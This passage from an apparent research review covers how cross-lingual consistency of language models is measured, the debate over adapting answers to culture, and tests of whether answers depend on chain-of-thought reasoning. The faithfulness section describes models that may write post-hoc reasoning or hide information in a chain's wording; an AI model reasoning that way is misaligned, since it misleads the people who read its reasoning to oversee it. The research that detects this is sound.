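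With ten candidates, a model that gives the same top answer in both languages to every question scores at least 0.63, which Qi and colleagues treat as highly consistent. They found much lower averages of 0.32 for both the encoder XLM-RoBERTa and mT5, and 0.25 for the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022.

They also compared BLOOM models of different sizes. From 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 21.1 to 27.8 percent and consistency (RankC) rose from 0.231 to 0.263. They concluded that size improves accuracy without visibly improving consistency. But on a 100-point scale, consistency rose about half as many points as accuracy, and the models are small by current standards.

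Ai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 10 billion parameters. They replaced the subject of an English statement with its name in another language, compared the top five completions from the model's full vocabulary, and found that scaling brought only limited gains. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages.

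Why two languages give consistent answers is less clear. In Qi and colleagues' data, RankC correlated strongly with the share of word pieces that two languages have in common (0.69 to 0.80 when overlap was measured on the test's own text). Asked in Russian, BLOOM correctly answered that David Cameron worked in London, but asked in Ukrainian, it answered Moscow. The two languages are closely related, but the two versions of the question shared few word pieces. Qi and colleagues suspected that larger vocabularies would reduce consistency because languages would share fewer pieces. Ai and colleagues tested this by comparing two similar encoders with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens. The encoder with the larger vocabulary was slightly more consistent, so shared word pieces help but are evidently not the only source of consistency.

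There is also some evidence that RankC is valid, because it predicted how much an edit made in English would affect a model's answers in other languages. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM's parameters so that, in English, it completed "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft". They then compared the model's relative scores for Apple and Microsoft in four other languages. In Spanish, which had a RankC of 0.52 with English, Microsoft's share rose from 0.07 to 0.88. In Greek, which had a RankC of 0.24, it rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The results for Vietnamese were similar to those for Spanish, and the results for Hungarian were similar to those for Greek. The experiment covered only six statements, but all of them showed this pattern.

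### Separating consistency from accuracy

A model that answers every factual question correctly is perfectly consistent, so improving accuracy tends to improve consistency too. But *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) found that the training method that raised accuracy most on questions like those in the training set was not the one that raised consistency most.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, propose a way to measure how much of a gain in consistency comes from accuracy. They sort pairs of answers into three states: both correct, one correct and both incorrect. They then take the consistency rate the old method had in each state and apply it to the mix of states under the new method:

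expected consistency = Σₛ P_old(same answer | s) × P_new(s)

Suppose the old method gives matching answers in every pair where both are correct, in none where only one is correct, and in 30 percent where both are wrong. A new method gets both answers right in 60 percent of pairs, only one right in 20 percent, and neither right in 20 percent. Its expected consistency is 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.66. If researchers observe 0.72, accuracy cannot explain the remaining 0.06.

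Diskind and colleagues used this test on methods that let a model think about a question in another language before answering. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, on facts from Wikidata. Letting the model choose the language raised accuracy from 39.3 to 70.6 percent for questions in Japanese, and from 66.5 to 74.3 percent for questions in English. Consistency rose 4.3 points more than accuracy could explain. When the method combined answers from a fixed set of languages, the unexplained rise in consistency was 6 points.

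This extra consistency may not be an improvement. When a question has one correct answer, two correct answers nearly always match, and a correct answer never matches a wrong one. The unexplained gain must therefore come mostly from pairs where both answers are wrong, so the model is repeating the same mistake in more languages. Diskind and colleagues value consistency in its own right because it makes a model's behaviour predictable for software built on it. A developer may find one recurring error easier to correct than several different ones, but the consistency doesn't help someone who only wants the right answer.

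### Comparing free-text answers

The measures so far need short answers that either match or do not. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) adapts them to questions without answer options. It draws ten answers at each of two temperatures, converts them to a standard English form and compares the two languages' distributions by Jensen-Shannon distance. A model that is undecided in both languages can therefore still count as consistent. However, two sets of ten draws from the same distribution will seldom match exactly, so even a perfectly consistent model would usually have a distance above zero.

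Longer answers can agree on some points and differ on others. An early approach turned each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and computed the cosine similarity between these representations. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 0.706 for GPT-3.5. The reference answers, which mean the same in every language, scored only 0.849, so part of the shortfall from 1 came from the measure itself. A similarity of 0.7 also doesn't show which facts differ.

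In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) developed a more informative method called *translate then evaluate*. They ask a model the same question in English and in another language, translate the second reply into English and compare the two replies with a tool built for English. This method needs no answer key and no separate evaluation tool for each language.

To compare the information in the replies, they wrote 150 questions on subjects such as chemistry and African history. A second model (Qwen) splits one reply into claims and checks whether the other reply supports each one. *Precision* is the share of the translated reply's claims that the English reply supports. A short, vague reply can have high precision while leaving almost everything out, so they also measure *recall*, the share of the English reply's claims that the translated reply supports. The final score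 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in MSQA's F score.

In one example, Llama 3 8B explains Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English but 85 in Hindi, and some of the Hindi version is wrong. If the English reply made ten claims and the Hindi reply made four, three of which matched claims in the English reply, precision would be 0.75, recall would be 0.3 and the score would be 0.43.

They also measured whether replies to people describing emotional difficulties showed the same kinds of empathy. Three classifiers check whether a reply expresses emotion, acknowledges the person's situation and asks about their feelings. Two replies count as consistent only if all three results match. The table gives average scores for six of their 12 models.

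| Model | Information, all 30 languages | Romance languages | Dravidian languages | Empathy, all 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

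Aya gave almost entirely different information in Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Telugu, which its developers had not listed among its training languages. It averaged 0.09 across all unlisted languages. Its empathy score still equalled that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so one kind of consistency is weak evidence of another. Larger models were mostly more consistent, although Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly below the smaller Flash-Lite.

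Translation errors probably explain only a small part of these differences. When Gupta and colleagues translated English replies into ten languages and back, the results scored 0.86 to 0.94 against the originals. Native speakers gave English translations of replies in ten languages an average of 4.26 out of 5 for keeping the information. They did not check whether translation preserves empathy.

But the back-translation check compares a text with itself, so it misses the differences in content that would also appear between two separate English replies to the same question. GPT-4o's 0.68 therefore reflects ordinary variation between replies as well as the effect of language. The comparison also uses the English reply as the reference without testing whether it is true, so the score drops if the Hindi reply corrects a mistake in the English one.

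### Cultural questions with one answer

Questions about a culture can also have a fixed answer, as long as it is clear which culture they concern. *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 27,000 multiple-choice questions about eight Asian countries. Local experts wrote the questions in each country's own languages, on subjects such as food, history and transport. Models then translated them into English, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. The correct option is the same in both versions, so a model that changes its answer is wrong in at least one of them, even for someone who thinks models should adapt to their users.

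Some countries have more than two versions of each question, and Zheng and colleagues' formula works for any number. For one question, it gives the share of all groups of s languages in which every answer matches:

consistency = matching groups of s languages / all groups of s languages

They average this over all the questions. Suppose a model answers A in three languages and B in a fourth. Three of the six pairs of languages match, so the consistency for pairs is 0.5. One of the four groups of three matches, so the consistency for groups of three is 0.25. For all four languages, it is 0. A study that covers more languages and requires all of them to match will therefore report lower consistency for the same model. The formula does not correct for chance agreement.

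Consistency between languages averaged 48 percent across the models. On questions about Mongolia, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65.2 percent consistency between Mongolian and English, while every open model stayed below 50 percent. Consistency was higher for Korea, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the worldwide spread of Korean media.

On questions about Singapore, no model gave the same answer in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil more than 45 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with agreement of 64.2 percent between English and Malay, 60.6 percent between English and Tamil and 55.2 percent between English and Chinese. They conclude that strong agreement between pairs does not guarantee agreement among all four. The four-language figure cannot exceed the lowest of the pairs, and it would be only about 21 percent if matching English in one language had no bearing on matching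 it in another. A result near 45 percent suggests that the model answers some questions consistently in every language and others consistently in only a few.

Accuracy alone would again have hidden much of this. GPT-4o got 71.4 percent of the text questions about Korea right in Korean and 68.8 percent in English, a gap of only 2.6 points. Gaps were larger elsewhere and, as on BLEnD, accuracy was often higher in English where the local language has little training text. But some answers change for reasons other than the model's knowledge. Zheng and colleagues mention a lineage among the ancestors of the Uyghurs that has a name in Chinese but no standard one in English, so even a careful English translation of a prompt may give the model less information.

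### Results for current models

The strongest recent models can be very consistent on an easier task. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, asked models whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. They used the same questions and proposed answers in 23 languages, and half of the proposed answers were correct. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 agreed with its English judgements 97.8 percent of the time and had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.95. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with its English judgements 85.7 percent of the time and had a kappa of 0.63.

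Older results for models used as judges were much lower. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu found an average Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3 in 2025, for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks differ, so not all of the increase is progress. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a single judge had a kappa of 0.55 and an accuracy of 56 percent on one set of questions, and a kappa of 0.24 and an accuracy of 74 percent on another. The consistency of judgements therefore depends on more than the model or its accuracy.

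Averages can also hide the languages where a model does badly. Jev, the main model Liu, Fan and Fu studied, is a cheaper model that outputs probabilities for each possible judgement instead of text. Its judgements in other languages matched its English ones 93.4 percent of the time on average, but only 77.5 percent in Yoruba. Being a low-resource language does not alone explain Yoruba's score, because Albanian, which they also class as low-resource, reached 96.8 percent.

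A change from the English judgement might be a correction, so Liu, Fan and Fu counted improvements and new errors separately. In low-resource languages, 10.5 percent of Jev's judgements changed from right to wrong and only 1.4 percent from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. These errors made up 8.25 percent of all its judgements in these languages, compared with 1.03 percent for GPT-6.1. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. A single agreement score would not distinguish these errors, although a model that accepts wrong answers in Yoruba puts its users at a different risk from one that rejects correct answers.

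## When an answer should change with the language

Someone who asks whether to tip after a restaurant meal should usually get a yes if the question is in English and a no if it is in Japanese. Researchers who hold the adaptation stance regard both answers as correct. They reason, as Bui and colleagues summarise it, that people who share a language also tend to share values and ways of making sense of the world, although language and culture are not interchangeable. An answer that suits one group of speakers may therefore be wrong for another.

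When the correct answer to a question differs between two languages, a model can't score perfectly on both cross-lingual stability and accuracy in each language. Suppose a test asks a model ten questions in English and Japanese. Six concern universal facts, and four concern customs that differ between the United States and Japan. A model that answers correctly for the United States in English and for Japan in Japanese gives matching answers on only six questions. A model that gives the American answer in both languages matches on all ten. The second model therefore scores higher on raw agreement, by 100 percent to 60, but the first scores higher on accuracy for Japanese users by the same margin.

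### Two literatures on medical questions

Medical researchers have taken both positions. Jin and colleagues, whose study Bui and colleagues place on the consistency side, treated departures from translated English reference answers as a danger to patients and concluded that it is better to ask in English. Xu and Hu found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English, and also rated depression as less severe in Chinese. If the English ratings are right, Chinese-speaking patients do not benefit from the lower severity ratings.

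Dey and colleagues studied a chatbot that answers Indian women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. They scored its replies with HealthBench, a medical test whose marking rules reflect Western practice. Diet advice lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and breastfeeding advice failed because it left out American federal law. Changing the answers to satisfy the test would have served these women worse.

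Medical guidelines can differ even when doctors share the same evidence. To decide which patients with osteoporosis (a loss of bone density) need treatment, the American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a tool that estimates fracture risk from about ten variables. The guideline for German-speaking countries uses a tool based on bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. Bui and colleagues call these differences subtle and attribute them to socioeconomic conditions and preferences as well as science.

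This is a good argument for adapting the answer to the patient's health system, but a weaker one for adapting it to the language of the question, which is only a clue to which guideline applies. A German speaker who lives in Texas, for example, will probably see a doctor who follows the American guideline rather than the German one.

### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States which of two stances they preferred. The respondents included 170 people who worked in medicine, 121 in natural language processing and 57 in anthropology. The first stance was that the language of a question should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own concepts of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to the medical practices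 of the culture that the language belongs to.

At least 75 percent of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Averaged across countries, 61.2 percent of NLP respondents and 53.7 percent of medical respondents chose consistency. Among medical respondents, 57 percent chose adaptation in the United States, 47 percent in Spain and 35 percent in Germany, and the difference between the United States and Germany was statistically significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that American professionals are more aware of cultural differences. As evidence, they found that the three countries rank in the same order by the share of their medical papers that deal with culture, but two rankings of three countries would match by chance one time in six.

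The German medical respondents were the only medical or NLP group whose preference differed significantly from an even split. The other groups were small, so they may still have leaned one way. Among the 21 Spanish NLP respondents, even a vote of 15 to 6 would not have reached significance. Many of the medical respondents were probably not physicians. In the United States, 35 of the 53 had no degree above a bachelor's, compared with 35 of 60 in Germany and 12 of 57 in Spain. Some of the difference between countries may therefore reflect different jobs.

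The forced choice is a bigger problem, because someone who wants patients in Germany to get German guidelines, whatever language they write in, agrees with neither option. Respondents could write in their own answer, but Bui and colleagues assigned these answers to one of the two stances where they could and excluded the rest. They chose the format to match the debate in the literature, and acknowledge that it cannot show whether people were thinking of medical content or of how a model communicates it. The most common view in the 44 relevant comments was that the content should stay the same while the communication adapts to the reader (13 comments). Other views were that language is not the same as culture (eight comments) and that adaptation could introduce harmful bias (seven comments).

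The researchers also asked 11 open models the same question. Without a persona, Aya Expanse chose adaptation in all 20 English runs and all 20 German runs, but consistency in all 20 Spanish runs.

### A stated persona

Resck and colleagues state where the user comes from in the prompt to avoid having to guess it. In their example, a British user gets the answer "Shakespeare" when the prompt is in English and "Cervantes" when it is in Spanish.

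To measure such changes, they use *singleton Fleiss's kappa*, which has the same formula as ordinary Fleiss's kappa:

κ_S = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is again the average share of language pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The difference is that each invalid reply, one that matches none of the available options, forms its own category, so it never agrees with another reply.

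Suppose a model answers A in five of eight languages and gives invalid replies in the other three. If researchers discard the invalid replies, the remaining five match and the observed agreement is 1. If they put all three in one "invalid" category, it is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (8 × 7), or 0.46, because the invalid replies count as agreeing with one another. If they give each invalid reply its own category, a singleton, it is (5 × 4) / (8 × 7), or 0.36. In a test of 391 questions in eight languages, the size Resck and colleagues used, these extra categories would add only about 0.00003 to chance agreement, Pₑ, if a tenth of the replies were invalid. A low κ_S can therefore mean either that a model changes its answers or that it often fails to give a usable one, and readers need the error rate to tell which.

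Resck and colleagues also trained three models to be more consistent. They asked each model every training question in all eight languages and used its most common answer as the target, provided that at least two languages shared it and no other answer tied with it. They then trained the model to prefer this answer to the different ones it had given in other languages. The method needs no answer key, so the target may be wrong.

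In the table, the persona columns are averages over eight nationalities. Adherence is the percentage of answers that match the persona's country.

| Model | κ_S without persona, before and after training | κ_S with persona, before and after | Adherence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309, 0.405 | 0.324, 0.409 | 42.4, 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409, 0.484 | 0.424, 0.473 | 49.9, 43.1 |
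| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581, 0.658 | 0.618, 0.664 | 58.4, 55.9 |

Before training, stating a nationality raised κ_S by only 0.015 to 0.037, so most of the disagreement between languages remained. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary instability between runs.

Consistency and adherence are different requirements. A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is perfectly consistent but ignores the persona. Another model might follow the persona only when the prompt is in Spanish. Training can improve one requirement and harm the other. It raised Llama's consistency when given a persona but lowered its adherence by 6.8 points. Resck and colleagues tested a variant of the training that recovered most of this loss. If each country has one suitable answer to a question, a model that always gives the persona's answer must also be consistent, so the two requirements are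 not fully orthogonal, although Resck and colleagues describe them that way.

The training also made the models more uniform when the prompt gave no persona. Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where a persona defines the expected culture, but their results suggest the effect is hard to confine to such prompts.

### Explicit and implicit cues

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* measures how much a model's answers depend on users stating their nationality, which most people don't do when they ask a question. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, which is right for the United States. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, so it had the local fact but did not give it by default.

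They call the difference the *explicit–implicit localisation gap*. For a Turkish user, it is

gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + question in English) − P(local answer | question in Turkish)

Each question offers a local answer and an American one. The gap was 35 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version. The largest gap was 68 points, for an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in Bengali. Because the formula changes the language as well as the cue, part of that gap may come from the model's poor Bengali rather than a preference for American answers.

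The gap also depends on the type of question. For the smaller Gemma model, stating where the user lives raised the share of local answers from 43 to 100 percent on questions about cities and from 61 to 91 percent on questions about names. A question about which name is common "here" has no right answer unless the location is known. On CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge, the share rose only from 75 to 86 percent. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions that gave no context. The study counts these refusals as failures, but a user who has not said where they live might prefer a clarifying question to a guess.

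Language does have some effect on answers even when users don't say where they live. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated models' answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It assigned most of them to a culture associated with the original language. However, the pumpkin example shows that users cannot rely on models to adapt to the language.

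Stating the user's country can also make a model's stories more alike and more stereotyped. The localisation study had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were. Adding the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma model and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A model acting as judge also found the stories more stereotyped. The researchers did not ask readers from the countries concerned, which they name as a limitation.

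### Whether consistency training erases cultural differences

The mathematics of one training method shows how a local answer could disappear. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, call a model consistent if it gives the same distribution of answers when it replies directly and when someone translates the question, gets the answer in the other language and translates it back. With exact translation, their method, *direct consistency optimisation* (DCO), trains the model towards

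π*(y | x₁) ∝ ρ(y | x₁) × ρ(y′ | x₂)^β₁

Here ρ is the original model, x₁ and x₂ are the same question in two languages, y′ is the translation of answer y, and β₁ sets how much the second language influences the first. The second language has a matching formula with β₂. If β₁ × β₂ = 1, the trained model ranks the answers identically in both languages.

Suppose the original model recommends tipping with a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Japanese. With both weights at 1, the product for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the product for "no" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The trained model recommends tipping with a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69, in both languages. Japanese users now usually get the American answer because the original model gave its preferred answer a higher probability in English (0.9) than in Japanese (0.8). With weights meant to preserve the English answers (0.1 for English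 and 10 for Japanese), the probability of "yes" in Japanese rises to almost 1.

For universal facts, it often helps to favor the answer from the language in which the model is more confident, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. In an experiment with English and Swahili, Liu and colleagues found that the weights that protect English raised Swahili accuracy by 4.24 points and kept English accuracy stable. The training changed 54 percent of the Swahili answers and 19 percent of the English ones. But for questions about customs, greater confidence in English may only reflect the larger amount of English text. Liu and colleagues warn that overly strict training could erase legitimate differences.

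*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) provides evidence of such losses. It tested four ways of bringing a model's languages closer together, using the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and six languages other than English. It measured general knowledge with translated academic questions and local knowledge with BLEnD questions that had their country names removed. On average, all four methods improved general knowledge by 0.3 to 2.3 points but reduced accuracy on BLEnD by up to 3.4 points. The three methods that involved training also made the model choose American or British answers more often.

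Some of the local knowledge was still there. Han and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states for questions with and without a country name, then added this difference while the model was answering. This raised one trained model's BLEnD accuracy from 46.9 to 48.1 percent. The layers (stages of the model's computation) where this worked best came later than those where a push towards English improved general knowledge, so combining the two improved both scores. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance is lost for good, but they showed only that one technique failed to recover it. Their training data also included conversations translated from English, whose American content may have caused some of the loss.

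*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found less damage. Training with DCO in several languages at once raised RankC by 7.5 to 20.4 points on questions like those in the training data. It found no systematic loss of accuracy from DCO on GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about regional facts and customs. On the 100 questions whose answers differ between English and Chinese, one Qwen model's accuracy fell by 0.17 points in English and rose by 0.50 in Chinese.

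This is only partly reassuring, because the models had trained on culture-independent questions and the training had little effect on GeoMLAMA, where RankC mostly rose by less than four points. When models wrote free answers to BLEnD questions that named no country, losses were more frequent outside English. The largest was 4.28 points, for a Gemma model that had trained on common-sense questions. A developer who trains only on culture-independent questions can expect modest side effects, but the study did not test training data that includes local customs.

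Forgetting may also cause a drop in local knowledge. Soegeng and colleagues found that their training reduced local-language scores in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, which they attribute to forgetting because these languages made up less than 1 percent of the cultural training data.

### Sorting the questions

Developers and evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by sorting questions before they train or score a model. A reasonable rule is that if the prompt states the user's persona or place, changing the language should not change the substance of the answer. Otherwise, the right behaviour depends on the type of question.

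| Type of question | Example | If only the language changes | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal fact | How a drug works | Same answer | Accuracy in each language, with agreement item by item |
| Place-dependent fact, place stated | The emergency number in Indonesia | Same answer | As for a universal fact |
| Place-dependent fact, no place stated | The emergency number | An answer that fits the likely place, or a question about where the user is | Accuracy against local answer keys, with credit for asking |
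| Value question | Whether to support a proposed law | Depends on the model's purpose | Distance from the relevant population's answers, or agreement if the model is meant to take one position |
| Stated persona | Which author a British user would name | Same answer, suited to the persona | κ_S and adherence, reported separately |

A few questions are about the language itself and need a separate answer key for each language. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave their annotators the example of asking for the grammatical gender of "sun", a question that has no answer in English.

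Value questions are the hardest to score. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that Mistral supported 17 percent of Swiss proposals in German but 82 percent in Romansh. This difference would count as adaptation only if Romansh speakers were far more likely than German speakers to vote yes. The model also refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, and counting refusals as no lowers its Romansh support to about 48 percent. Researchers need each language group's actual votes and the model's refusal rate to judge such a difference.

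Strict supporters of consistency would not want the model to guess an unstated place from the language, because many languages are spoken in several countries. They would want it to ask, or to list the possibilities. Many of the anthropologists in Bui and colleagues' survey would presumably object for a different reason, since the option they chose ties concepts of illness to the language itself. They might not accept that a stated nationality is enough to decide the answer, or that medical facts are universal. Bui and colleagues cite the developers of a Chinese medical test, who argue that a single standard overlooks traditional Chinese medicine. Whoever sorts the questions has to take a side in these disagreements. A single reply can also contain more than one type of claim, for example when it explains how a drug works and then recommends when to prescribe it, so evaluators would have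 to score its claims separately.

No study has yet shown whether uniform or locally adapted answers help users more. Bui and colleagues found that neither side had tested its position by measuring this. Dey and colleagues did not examine how the chatbot's answers served the women who received them, and Jin and colleagues did not check whether English answers were more useful to the people asking. A survey of professionals cannot show which kind of answer helps users more. Researchers could instead give patients either a uniform or a locally adapted answer about cancer screening, then check whether they understood it and got the screening their own health system recommends.

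## Faithfulness as dependence of the answer on the written reasoning

Researchers who define faithfulness as reliance reason that if the chain of thought produced the answer, damaging the chain should change the answer. In the Lyon case, if someone edits the model's sentence about French law to say 21 and the model still answers 18, the answer must have come from somewhere else. These tests don't require an answer key because they only compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

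### Four ways to damage a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the interventions that later studies adapted. They wanted to detect three ways a chain of thought can mislead readers. A model may settle on an answer first and write reasons afterwards, which they call post-hoc reasoning. It may use the extra tokens as computing time and ignore their meaning. Or it may hide useful information in the wording, where people would not notice it.

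*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* gives the example of a model that has to calculate 5!. Its chain of thought states that 5! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that the product is 120, and that the final answer is 120.

- *Early answering* cuts the chain short, for example after the first sentence, and asks for the answer. A model that still answers 120 did not need the rest.
- *Adding mistakes* changes one step, so that the product becomes 100. The model continues the chain from there. If it then answers 100, it followed the chain.
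- *Filler tokens* replace the whole chain with dots. If the dots raise accuracy as much as the real chain does, the model only needed the computing time.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the chain but keeps its meaning. If accuracy falls, the original wording carried hidden information.

With early answering and added mistakes, a changed answer is a sign of faithfulness. With paraphrasing it is a sign of the opposite.

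Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests, sampling 100 reasoning chains per question, with an average of four sentences per chain. They cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model's answer matched its answer after the full chain. Their summary score is the area above the curve of this match rate against the share of the chain kept. The score is 0 if the model gives its final answer from the start, and about 0.5 if it first gives that answer halfway through the chain and keeps it from then on.

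| Test | Score, early answering | Score, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60 percent of the answers on algebra, but fewer than 10 percent on the three science tests. The model did not always rely on the chain more where it improved accuracy more. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other test except algebra. Filler tokens never raised accuracy, so there was no sign that the model used extra tokens for hidden computation. Paraphrasing the chain hardly lowered accuracy, so there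 was also no sign that the model relied on information hidden in the chain's wording.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often a chain of reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models relied less on the chain when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that larger models write less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They conceded that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers, and that each test can rule out only one kind of unfaithfulness.

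### Scoring the damage

A changed answer is a coarse signal, because damage can weaken a model's preference for an answer without overturning it. When researchers can read a model's probabilities, they can measure these smaller effects. Let *z* be the probability of the original answer given the intact chain, and *z*′ its probability given the damaged chain. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, use three scores:

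- the drop in probability, Δp = z − z′
- the drop in log-probability, Δlog p = ln z − ln z′
- the answer flip, Φ, which is 1 if another answer becomes the most probable and 0 otherwise.

The table applies them to four invented cases.

| Case | z | z′ | Δp | Δlog p | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 1 |
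| D | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 1 |

The flip is the only effect a user would notice, but it misses case A. The drop in probability can't exceed *z*, so case C scores far below case B even though both answers lost about 99 percent of their probability. This affects comparisons between languages because models are usually less certain in languages with little training text. The drop in log-probability has no such cap, which is why Resck and colleagues mainly use it. But it scores case D twice as high as case B, although the model no longer gives its original answer in either, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average.

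The two continuous scores ranked answers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. The flip correlated less strongly with them. For added mistakes, its correlation with either score was 0.48, because most drops left the answer unchanged.

### Getting a model to reason in another language

Testing whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning in Telugu requires a model that reasons in Telugu, and many models don't, even when the question is in Telugu. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using eight open reasoning models that write a long chain of reasoning (a "thinking trace") between two special markers before they answer. Six were smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and two came from the Qwen3 family.

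In one method, they added an instruction in the intended language, such as "Please always think in German", to the prompt. In the other, which they call prompt hacking, they wrote the first sentence of the trace in that language and let the model continue. They then measured language compliance, the share of sentences in the trace written in the intended language. The table shows some of their results on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions.

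| Model and language | Compliance with instruction (%) | Accuracy (%) | Compliance with first sentence supplied (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Swahili | 2 | 48 | 96 | 24 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bengali | 0 | 69 | 91 | 52 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, Yoruba | 20 | 28 | 94 | 25 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, Yoruba | 16 | 26 | 97 | 8 |
| R1-Llama-70B, Bengali | 1 | 51 | 91 | 62 |

Models that ignored the instruction mostly reasoned in English. Supplying the first sentence usually made them switch languages, and their accuracy usually fell. The change in accuracy varied widely, and R1-Llama-70B became 11 points more accurate in Bengali. R1-Qwen-7B scored 8 percent in Yoruba, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

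The change of language may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. On maths problems in Swahili, R1-Llama-70B already wrote 90 percent of its sentences in Swahili when instructed to. Supplying the first sentence left this figure almost unchanged, at 86 percent, but accuracy fell from 85 to 62 percent, so the inserted sentence itself can evidently reduce accuracy. Any test of forced Swahili reasoning therefore measures a model in a state that most users would never see.

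### Swapping reasoning between languages

Zhao and colleagues then gave a model a question in one language with the trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked for an immediate answer. They used MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. R1-Qwen-14B solved 88 percent of the Chinese problems with its Chinese traces, but only 40 percent with its Telugu traces. On the Telugu problems, its accuracy rose from 28 percent with its Telugu traces to 87 percent with its Chinese ones.

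This is strong evidence that the answer depends on the trace, since the model could solve most of the problems in Chinese, yet poor Telugu reasoning led it to wrong answers. But this result does not show that the model followed the argument. Lanham and colleagues found that the last steps of a chain almost always state the final answer, so a model that only copied that answer would produce the same results.

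The language of the question had a smaller effect. With Swahili traces, R1-Qwen-14B solved 33 percent of the problems when the question was in English and 26 percent when it was in Swahili. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English before swapping them usually raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models make better use of reasoning in English even when its meaning is the same, although translation may also improve badly written passages.

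They also measured the overlap between the questions answered correctly before and after a swap, using the measure already described for answers in two languages. The overlap was higher between related languages such as German and English.

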